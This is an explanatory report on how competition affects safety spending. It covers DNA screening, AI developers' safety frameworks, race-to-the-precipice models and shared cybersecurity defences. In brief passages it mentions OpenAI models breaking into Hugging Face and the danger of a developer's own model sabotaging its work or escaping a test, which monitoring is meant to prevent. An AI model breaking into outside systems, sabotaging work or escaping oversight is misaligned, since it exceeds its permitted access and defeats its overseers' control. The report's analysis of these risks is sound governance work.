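Screening DNA orders costs the company money and sometimes delays honest customers. If a company earns $10 on a typical order and screening costs $5, it gives up half its profit on every order to stop a dangerous one it may never receive. A rival that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. As DNA gets cheaper, screening also takes up a larger share of each order's price, because an ambiguous match may need a biologist's time, which doesn't get cheaper too.

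Many companies screen orders anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to common screening rules, and the group has put its share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. Its members probably see a smaller share of dangerous orders, because a determined buyer looks for a seller that doesn't screen and needs to find only one. Screening therefore mostly stops buyers who are careless or badly informed, just as refusals mostly stop amateurs when an open-weight model is available.

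A rule for the whole market would remove the rival's advantage, but governments have been slow to make one. In 2024 the United States published a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, which would have given sellers a commercial reason to screen without requiring them to. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but that deadline passed without one. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the proposal will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

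AI developers face a similar commercial penalty for caution, and some have reserved the right to loosen their safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. But a late law would be more effective for DNA than for AI. A DNA company has to make and ship every order, so a law passed years late can still stop the next one. Once people have downloaded a model, a law can restrict the developer's next release but cannot recall the copies.

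## One developer's safety spending in a competitive race

An AI developer that slows down to make its models safer may lose its lead, just as a DNA company that screens its orders loses some profit to rivals that don't. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next leading model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (making models behave as people intend). Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

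OpenAI had made similar sacrifices in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

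A developer that spends time and money on safety makes its own models safer, but its rivals' models stay as dangerous as they were. This still helps when the danger is an accident in the developer's own laboratory. If Anthropic prevents one there, fewer accidents happen, whatever Google does. But if the main danger is that a careless company builds the most powerful system first, spending six weeks on precautions may help that company do so.

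### What developers say about their rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. Anthropic's first, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if adequate protections were not ready in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

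Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that this has not happened yet.

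Regardless of its rivals, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and to publish reports on the risks of its models. Three further commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to.
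- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. They also leave out a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors in that race, so it has not promised to delay, although haste may be most dangerous there. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and its November delay shows that it sometimes will. But a rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to do so.

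In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's policy change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

OpenAI's equivalent clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still applied it on 1 September, when its *Path to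 Astra* classed a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Its conditions would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but would still let it weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 40 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 50 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that this added little to the overall risk, which is easier the worse the rival's safeguards are. One critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

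Google DeepMind made the collective argument most directly in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025. It described some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and warned that its own adoption might depend on theirs. The company replaced that version in September 2025 and again on 17 April 2026, so the passage is evidence of its thinking in early 2025, not of its current terms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the current version, finds that it improves on the last one but still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

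The argument that one developer's protections achieve little unless its rivals adopt them too applies to some protections better than others. It fits misuse and theft, because a refused customer can try another developer and a spy can steal a powerful model from whichever developer has the weakest security. It fits much less well when the danger is that a developer's own model will sabotage its work or escape from a test. Monitoring that model prevents harm even if nobody else monitors theirs, so a rival's carelessness is a weak reason to stop monitoring.

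### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the standard model of developers cutting safety to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and builds on it. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

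Without a disaster, the winning team receives 1 and each losing team receives 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds another team winning. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win with a level just below 0.4. The rival then expects almost 0.4, more than the 0.3 (half of 0.6) it expects if the leader wins, so it lowers its safety level and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win, and would expect no more than the 0.2 it gets by losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

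| Lead | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Anthropic's first conditional commitment follows the same logic, because it promises the most caution when Anthropic has a lead it can give up. In the model, however, slowing down too early can increase the risk. If a leader loses half of a 0.2 lead before the final stretch and gains no lasting safety from the delay, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Amodei would presumably reply that the final stretch has begun, since his announcement calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" (quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

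Lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead, as the last row shows. A windfall clause is meant to reduce enmity by having developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profit, so that losing the race is less bad.

Armstrong and his co-authors find that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, since the top two will tend to be closer in capability. More surprisingly, they find that information about rivals' progress can also raise the risk, because a team that knows how close its rival is has more reason to cut precautions to the exact level that wins.

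More recent work finds that information can have the opposite effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. The two results are compatible. In a single contest, knowing a rival's position helps a team to undercut it. But when firms meet repeatedly and are trying to slow down together, each needs to see whether the other is cheating. Disclosure is therefore safer once developers have an agreement to enforce.

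*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three sources: impatience for returns, the part of a disaster's harm that a firm leaves out of its calculations, and the wish to take the prize before a rival does. If rivals promised to slow down, that wish would weaken, but the firm would be as impatient as before.

The older model has one race, one winner and no accidents along the way, whereas real developers release many models and can learn from failures. It also assumes that a trailing team gives up when the leader is far enough ahead, but people may do the opposite. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe choice. If company boards behave like this,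 a leader that slows down could make its rivals less inclined to develop unsafely. It's far from certain that boards do, since they have lawyers, investors and more at stake than participants in an experiment.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

A new method that makes AI systems safer at no cost may not reduce total risk. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and several co-authors examined why, using a model of the trade-off between safety and performance. Each competitor in the model divides its resources between the two, and a more powerful system needs more safety work to stay equally safe. A better safety method makes any given system safer, but it also encourages competitors to build more powerful ones, so total risk can fall, stay the same or rise.

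Suppose a laboratory is deciding how many large training runs to carry out in a year. Each run has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident that would cost the laboratory $10 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. The laboratory carries out every run worth more than $200 million.

| Training run | Value with a close rival | Value without one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million | $500 million |
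| Second | $300 million | $300 million |
| Third | $180 million | $90 million |
| Fourth | $120 million | $60 million |
| Fifth | $80 million | $40 million |

In both cases, the laboratory stops after two runs, and its chance of an accident is about 4 per cent a year. The new method then halves the danger of each run, which lowers the expected loss to $100 million. Without a close rival, the third run is still not worth it, so the risk falls to about 2 per cent. With a close rival, the third and fourth runs become worthwhile, because the laboratory would lose customers if it fell behind. It therefore does four runs at 1 per cent each, and its risk is again about 4 per cent.

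The improvement gives the laboratory two more valuable runs for the same risk. But the people who would suffer from an accident are no safer, and they may be worse off if the extra runs produce more powerful models whose accidents do more damage. If the fifth run were worth $110 million, the risk would rise to 5 per cent. A limit of three runs a year would keep it at 3 per cent.

*Racing to the precipice* gives a more hopeful answer, because speed in its model determines who wins but does not itself make a system more dangerous. If a new method halved the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the team with a 0.2 lead could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. So the models differ partly in whether developers would use safer methods to build something riskier.

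Economists have argued over the same effect in cars for fifty years. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American safety rules had saved no lives overall, because protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars without a significant increase among those outside them. Offsetting behaviour is possible, but it does not necessarily cancel the whole benefit. It may be stronger among AI developers in a race, since most drivers gain little by arriving first.

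AI frameworks deliberately allow some offsetting by letting a developer go ahead with a more dangerous model once it has strong enough safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. Better safeguards then bring the next release forward, and the aim is to keep risk at an acceptable level rather than as low as possible. Whether that is reasonable depends on who decides what is acceptable, which at present is mostly the developer.

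In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. A modest safety improvement could therefore do harm if it made racing look tolerable to firms that had held back out of fear.

### How one developer's caution spreads

A developer's safety spending can also make its rivals safer. Amodei (2026) describes this effect, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt published safety methods, and good practice attracts staff those companies want to hire. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

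Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, which justifies building powerful models as a way to improve everyone else's. He also doesn't name the practices, and interest in a practice doesn't show that anyone adopted it. There is better evidence that safety frameworks have spread. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first full policy that September. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third major developer to have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, in a version that predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

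Developers published safety frameworks partly because others had done so and partly because governments persuaded 16 companies to promise them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Publishing a framework is also far easier than delaying a model, so the twelve published frameworks don't show that all twelve companies are careful.

Specific safeguards have also spread, though it is hard to say why. In May 2025, Anthropic added filters against biological weapons requests to Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with similar protection. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, or both companies' models may have become similarly dangerous at about the same time, leading each company to the same obvious safeguard. Anthropic's third conditional commitment, to try to match a rival's better safeguard, would make copying more deliberate.

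Law has done more to make the practice hard to abandon. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Most large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

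These laws have changed what companies publish. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a second framework explaining how its practices meet the California law and the European code, while keeping its voluntary framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. This separation limits the laws' effect, because a regulator enforces the legal document while the company can change the more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less.

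The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

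A leading developer can also spread weak rules. In October, safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The evidence on customers is limited. Amodei says only that they "sometimes" have the same effect as recruits. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, so investors did not obviously punish it for caution. But one day's share price is weak evidence of whether a hospital or a bank will pay more for a safer model, and a rival would need to see lost sales before customer demand led it to copy the practice.

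### Telling the two effects apart

Anthropic's delay is a small test of both accounts. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports slowing frontier development through collective action among laboratories combined with government measures. A company can express such support without changing its plans, so stronger evidence that caution spreads would be a rival postponing a planned run, moving researchers to safety work or adopting the 14-day wait before any law required it. A rival that brought a run forward to take advantage of the delay would be evidence for the race.

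Outsiders usually can't see planned dates, and a company that announces a delay may have been running late anyway. Anthropic has begun to place evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. If its rivals accepted them too, the evaluators could record a company's schedule before a competitor's announcement and compare it with what happened afterwards.

Offsetting has to be measured differently, because developers tend to report how safe each model is, and in the example each training run became twice as safe while the laboratory's total risk stayed the same. An evaluator would have to measure, before and after a developer adopts a new safety method, how many risky runs it carries out, how much freedom it gives its models and how many serious incidents follow. If incidents per run fall and the number of runs hardly changes, the method has reduced risk. If the developer also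 carries out more runs or builds more powerful models, the evaluator has to estimate whether it would have done so anyway, preferably by comparing it with developers that had not yet adopted the method.

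## Ways of providing shared defences

AI developers can copy a rival's safeguards, but a rural hospital or a volunteer software maintainer has no way to reproduce Google's security team. Someone else has to provide part of their protection, or the law has to require their suppliers to provide it. Governments and companies have tried several ways of doing this, and researchers have carefully measured a few of them.

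### Paying for open-source repairs

Open-source software is a public good, but some of its users are rich enough to pay for part of its upkeep even if everyone else free rides. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing came with $4 million in donations. Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, writes in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that $2.5 million went to the foundation's security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The same two programmes manage $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to daily.dev's *Linux Foundation announces $12.5M for open source security*. Those grants are meant to help maintainers cope with the surge in AI-generated reports.

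Credits mostly pay for finding flaws, but the shortage is of maintainers' time to repair them. If a repair takes ten hours at $100 an hour, as in the earlier example, fixing the roughly 4,500 reported flaws still awaiting repair in November would cost $4.5 million. That is slightly more than Anthropic's April donations and less than a twentieth of the credits. But money can buy this time only if maintainers have spare hours, and many already have full-time jobs.

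Zemlin hopes that AI will write the repairs too. He reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, was sceptical at first but now finds some AI-generated patches "pretty good". If AI can write usable patches, credits could pay for repairs as well as reports, though somebody would still have to review the patches.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has published more results than most funders. Since November 2024 its Secure Open Source Fund has paid maintainers to attend a three-week security programme. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that the first 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities detected by GitHub's scanner. A later group of 67 projects shared $670,000, or $10,000 each. According to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), 99 per cent of that group finished with GitHub's core security features switched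 on. If the first 71 projects also received $10,000 each, each fix cost about $650.

That would be cheap, but GitHub is reporting on its own fund and does not compare these projects with similar ones that received nothing. Maintainers willing to spend three weeks on security training might have fixed many of the flaws anyway. Also, not every scanner warning is a flaw an attacker could use.

Help with finding flaws can even lead an owner to withdraw its code from public view. According to OpenSSF, NHS England, which runs the English health service, closed public access to some of its code after receiving vulnerability reports through Glasswing. This hides flaws from some attackers, but it also shuts out people who might have reported them. Under later guidance, public bodies should keep publicly funded code open by default.

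### Sharing warnings

Attackers learn from every target, but each organisation sees mainly the attacks on itself. Sharing warnings would narrow this gap, but, as Bono argued, the firm that shares gets little of the benefit. To encourage sharing, a scheme can limit warnings to members who contribute, but this excludes small organisations that have nobody to write reports.

A public agency can avoid the problem by collecting the information itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American civilian organisations defend themselves, publishes the catalogue of exploited flaws that Heaton used. The security company Bitsight found that organisations repaired flaws in the catalogue 3.5 times as fast as other flaws, according to a news story republished by Proteus Cyber. The catalogue probably accounts for only part of this difference, because firms have other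 reasons to hurry when attackers are exploiting a flaw. Moody's found a much smaller gap between exploited flaws and others.

The European Union has made some sharing compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are using, along with severe security incidents. The law covers hardware and software from baby monitors to phone apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must send:

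- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a repair becoming available, or within a month of the fuller notification if the problem is an incident.

Organisations that support open-source projects must report too, to the extent that they take part in development. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) that one online form sends the report to the manufacturer's national response team, the teams in other countries where the product is on sale, and ENISA itself. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026) noted that the system was still not running in late June, but Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports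 that it was live by 14 September.

These reports would be useful to attackers, since many will describe flaws that have no repair yet. The law limits this danger by requiring reports only on flaws that someone is already exploiting. The European Commission also allows a national team to delay passing on a report for cybersecurity reasons in exceptional circumstances. But a delay leaves defenders in other countries uninformed, which reduces the benefit of sharing. The reports go to authorities, so a hospital benefits only if an authority turns them into a warning that its staff can act on.

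### Cleaning up infected machines

Varian's home-computer owner would pay little to stop the machine from attacking Amazon, but the owner's internet provider can intervene. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this in a randomised trial with a European provider that had several million customers. Customers in the trial had devices infected with Mirai, malicious software that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment to attack others.

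The provider quarantined some customers, blocking all but 41 websites and showing them a page that explained how to remove the infection. They could still reach their bank and email, and could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form saying what they had done. The provider emailed the same advice to a second group and told a third group nothing for 14 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
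|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine cleaned about 18 more customers in every hundred than doing nothing, and worked much faster. Email made no detectable difference. A customer counted as clean only if the infection did not reappear in the following three weeks. In a separate group of 97 quarantined customers, only five had another infection over the next five months.

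The infection also disappeared for a high proportion of customers who heard nothing, because restarting a device removes Mirai even when nobody is trying to remove it. A provider that quarantined everybody, without a comparison group, and reported a 92 per cent success rate would have counted many infections that would have disappeared anyway.

The trial covered one provider and one kind of malicious software, and only infections that the provider could see. The provider relied on a daily list from Shadowserver, a non-profit that shares data on compromised machines. On a typical day, the list included only about a tenth of the infected machines that the researchers' most sensitive monitoring detected. The provider also did not quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will spread widely, because providers pay for the support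 calls while most of the benefit goes to people the infected machines would have attacked.

National campaigns have a worse record. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied the removal of Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in 2008. Defenders cut the attackers off from most of the infected machines early in 2009, and the attackers later abandoned them. After that, changes in the number of infections mostly reflected how quickly owners cleaned their computers. The study followed 62 countries for almost six years, including several with national centres that helped internet providers notify customers and advised on removal.

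Those centres had no visible effect on how fast infections declined, and nearly a million machines remained infected. Some providers may have thought it was not worth making calls about a worm that nobody controlled. Staff at the German centre said much of their country's response took place before the centre opened in 2010. The result fits the trial's finding that advice alone achieves little, but for these reasons it does not show that such centres are useless against an active threat.

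Conficker also switched off Windows updates, which blocked the easiest remedy. Softpedia's *Cleaning Up Botnets Is Slower than Replacing Windows XP Machines* reports that the researchers found more infections in countries where more people used unlicensed software, and that they urge manufacturers to give automatic updates even to people who have not paid. A manufacturer gains little from this, but it would benefit everyone those machines might attack. Automatic updates suit small organisations because they need no action from the owner, although a faulty one can reach every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

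### Free scanning

A public agency can also check other organisations' systems from outside and tell the owners about any weaknesses it finds. Britain's vulnerability monitoring service scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness. GDS, the government's digital service, runs it free of charge for those bodies. In February 2026 the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%* reported that the median time to fix weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to 8 for those in internet addresses, and from 53 days to 32 for others. The service was resolving about 400 weaknesses a month.

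Besides sending an email, the service explains how to fix each problem and keeps checking until somebody has done so, which may be why it seems to work better than the provider's messages. But the before-and-after figures have no comparison group. The announcement also describes the 50 days in two different ways, as time during which a weakness could go unnoticed and as time taken to fix a weakness after an alert. If the service mainly made owners aware of weaknesses sooner, it would still be useful, but it would not have made them fix weaknesses six times faster.

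CISA offers American infrastructure operators a similar service. According to Cybersecurity Dive, average repair times among those enrolled fell from 60 days to 30 between August 2022 and August 2024, though CISA called the effect moderate. CISA's report covered almost 7,800 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges* reports that the number of exploitable services, meaning entry points visible from the internet, fell from 12 per organisation to about 8, while enrolment rose by 201 per cent.

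That growth makes the averages hard to interpret. If the original members had 12 exploitable services each, and two new members with 6 each joined for every original one, the average would fall to 8 without anybody fixing anything. To find the effect of scanning, CISA would have to follow the same organisations over time and compare them with others still waiting to join. A waiting list would make this easy, and the agency could choose at random who joins first.

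### When the provider is short of staff

Many organisations that use free public services have no alternative, so cuts at one agency can weaken all of them at once. Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's staff, have left since President Trump returned to office. They include the main person behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) adds that the agency has less capacity to hunt for intruders.

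*CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) lists six kinds of free assessment that CISA stopped offering in late August, including reviews of ransomware readiness. Vulnerability scanning is not on the list. CISA said the services it dropped were redundant, but they may not have been for the smallest operators. In *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, McKay (2026) quotes a former official on local water utilities with around 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time".

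CISA is hiring again and has begun a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House's 2027 budget request would cut CISA's budget by $386 million and eliminate 867 positions, leaving 2,865 employees. Congress softened the previous request and may do so again. Nobody has measured how the cuts have affected the organisations that relied on CISA, and Democratic members of Congress have asked the government's auditors to find out.

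Some shared defences are worth getting from more than one provider. Scanning the public internet is cheap enough for a state government, a non-profit organisation and a national agency to do it separately, and each may find problems that the others miss. In-person help is harder to duplicate because it depends on scarce staff.

### What public health can teach

Campaigns to clean up infected computers grew partly out of proposals to treat the infections as a public health problem. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* develops the comparison and proposes a Cyber Public Health System for the United States. It credits public health with about 25 of the more than 30 years added to American life expectancy since 1900. The proposal draws on the public health practices of surveillance, preventive measures such as vaccination, and coordinated response to outbreaks.

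Surveillance is the strongest part of the case. American health officials can say how many people caught measles last year because doctors report cases under a common definition. There is no comparable count of data breaches, because organisations define a breach differently, report voluntarily and miss some altogether. Researchers also disagree about whether to count people, devices or organisations. Without such counts, it is hard to tell whether any of the defences in this section has reduced harm. Europe's new reports will help, but they count problems in products rather than the organisations those problems damaged.

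The paper also argues that controlled trials should be easier to run in cybersecurity than in medicine, because people can wipe a computer and restart it. The Mirai trial shows that this can work. But wiping a hospital's computers does not bring back stolen records or make up for a delayed operation, so the argument applies better to machines than to the harm their failure causes.

Vaccination is a good model for defending against software that spreads by itself. Suppose each infected machine would infect two others if none had protection. If 60 per cent of machines have complete protection, each infection leads to 0.8 others on average, so the outbreak dies out and the unprotected 40 per cent benefit too.

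A worm has to spread from one machine to the next, but a criminal can search for unprotected machines and attack them directly. If a criminal attacks 100 out of 1,000 machines each month, each machine has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. Once 600 are protected, the criminal can aim all 100 attacks at the other 400, whose chance rises to one in four. Protecting some machines can therefore make a criminal more likely to attack the rest, even while it reduces their risk from a worm.

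The paper acknowledges that diseases evolve, but it says little about opponents who adapt on purpose. Unlike a virus, an attacker can read a published warning and change methods the same day. Trial results may also go out of date faster in cybersecurity, so defenders would need to repeat their trials. They would also have to keep some details of their surveillance secret, which is awkward for a system whose value depends on sharing.

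### Rules and liability for software makers

Manufacturers introduce many weaknesses and can fix them more cheaply than thousands of customers can. Suppose safer software would add $2 to the cost of making a camera, and each camera without it has a 1 per cent chance of being used in an attack that causes $500 of damage to strangers. The software would be worth adding, because the expected loss without it is $5 per camera. But neither the manufacturer nor the buyer bears that loss, so the cheaper camera sells.

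Liability would make the manufacturer pay the $5 and let it find the best remedy. This works poorly for cameras, because an attack may use 100,000 of them and a victim can hardly sue over each one. It works better when a flaw in one product ruins an identifiable customer. Liability can also shift losses without reducing them if it falls on someone who can't prevent them. American banks' fraud losses fell after the card networks changed their liability rules, but shops' losses rose.

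A minimum standard does not require victims to trace anything, and it makes the weakest products on the market more secure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets such a standard. Its full product rules apply from December 2027, and manufacturers will remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will pay first and presumably pass some of the cost on to buyers.

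Nobody can yet measure what the rules achieve. They will take years to reach most users because people keep routers and cameras for a long time. A standard can also become outdated or encourage firms to document compliance without improving security. A fair test would compare how often attackers take over devices made before and after the deadline, allowing for the devices' age.

### Insurance

An insurer can reward good security with lower premiums, and it has a broader view than any one client. In the example of ten firms whose protection only diverts the attacker, the first firm gains by paying 8 to avoid a loss of 10. If one insurer covered all ten, its total claims would not fall, so it would have no reason to offer a discount. Even an insurer covering three of the ten would save only about 7.8, less than the 8 spent on protection, because some of the diverted attacks would hit its other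 two clients. Insurers would do better to reward protection that stops attacks or helps to catch attackers.

An insurer that covers a small part of the market has much less reason to care where attacks go. Insurers also struggle with failures that hit many clients at once. If 100 clients each stand to lose $1 million when a shared product fails, and it fails once in 200 years, claims average only $0.5 million a year. But the insurer needs access to $100 million in the year the product fails. It can charge more, limit how many clients use the same product or exclude such failures from the policy. Excluding them protects the insurer but leaves its clients without cover for the largest loss.

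### Subsidies and free riding

Public money can replace private money instead of adding to it. In the earlier example, two firms depend on one system, and its safety depends on their total effort. Firm A does about three units of work at $1 million each, which brings the chance of failure down to 5 per cent. If a government donates one unit, A does one unit less, so taxpayers save A $1 million and the chance of failure stays at 5 per cent.

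To reach 4 per cent, the best level for the two firms together, the government would have to do all the work itself, which would cost about $3.2 million. If it instead paid a fifth of A's costs, A would choose 4 per cent and the government would spend about $0.64 million. Matching grants therefore suit companies that already look after the open-source software they use. Gifts make more sense for volunteers and rural hospitals, because they have little spending of their own to cut.

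Kunreuther and Heal find the same difficulty with investments in knowledge, such as research. One firm's discovery helps others that did not pay for it, so when some firms invest, the rest have less reason to. Subsidizing a few firms therefore cannot lead the rest to invest. It can where each firm's protection makes protection more worthwhile for the others, as with the airlines that screened bags once the most dangerous one did.

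A government often won't know which kind of group it faces. Paying for better security at a supplier that could infect ten banks is fairly safe either way, because the banks become safer even if none of them improves its own security in response. But paying the most dangerous firms also rewards them for carelessness, and others may put off repairs in the hope of being paid. The government can avoid this by requiring suppliers to meet a standard and subsidising only those that cannot afford to.

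## Whether private protection adds up against a civilization-wide catastrophe

Subsidies and standards can make a hospital or a bank safer from ordinary losses, which fall on a few organisations at a time. An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system beyond human control could harm everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts an event as devastating to civilization if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. In such an event, a company with perfect defences would still lose customers, suppliers and perhaps its electricity, so its safety would depend on whether anyone caused one.

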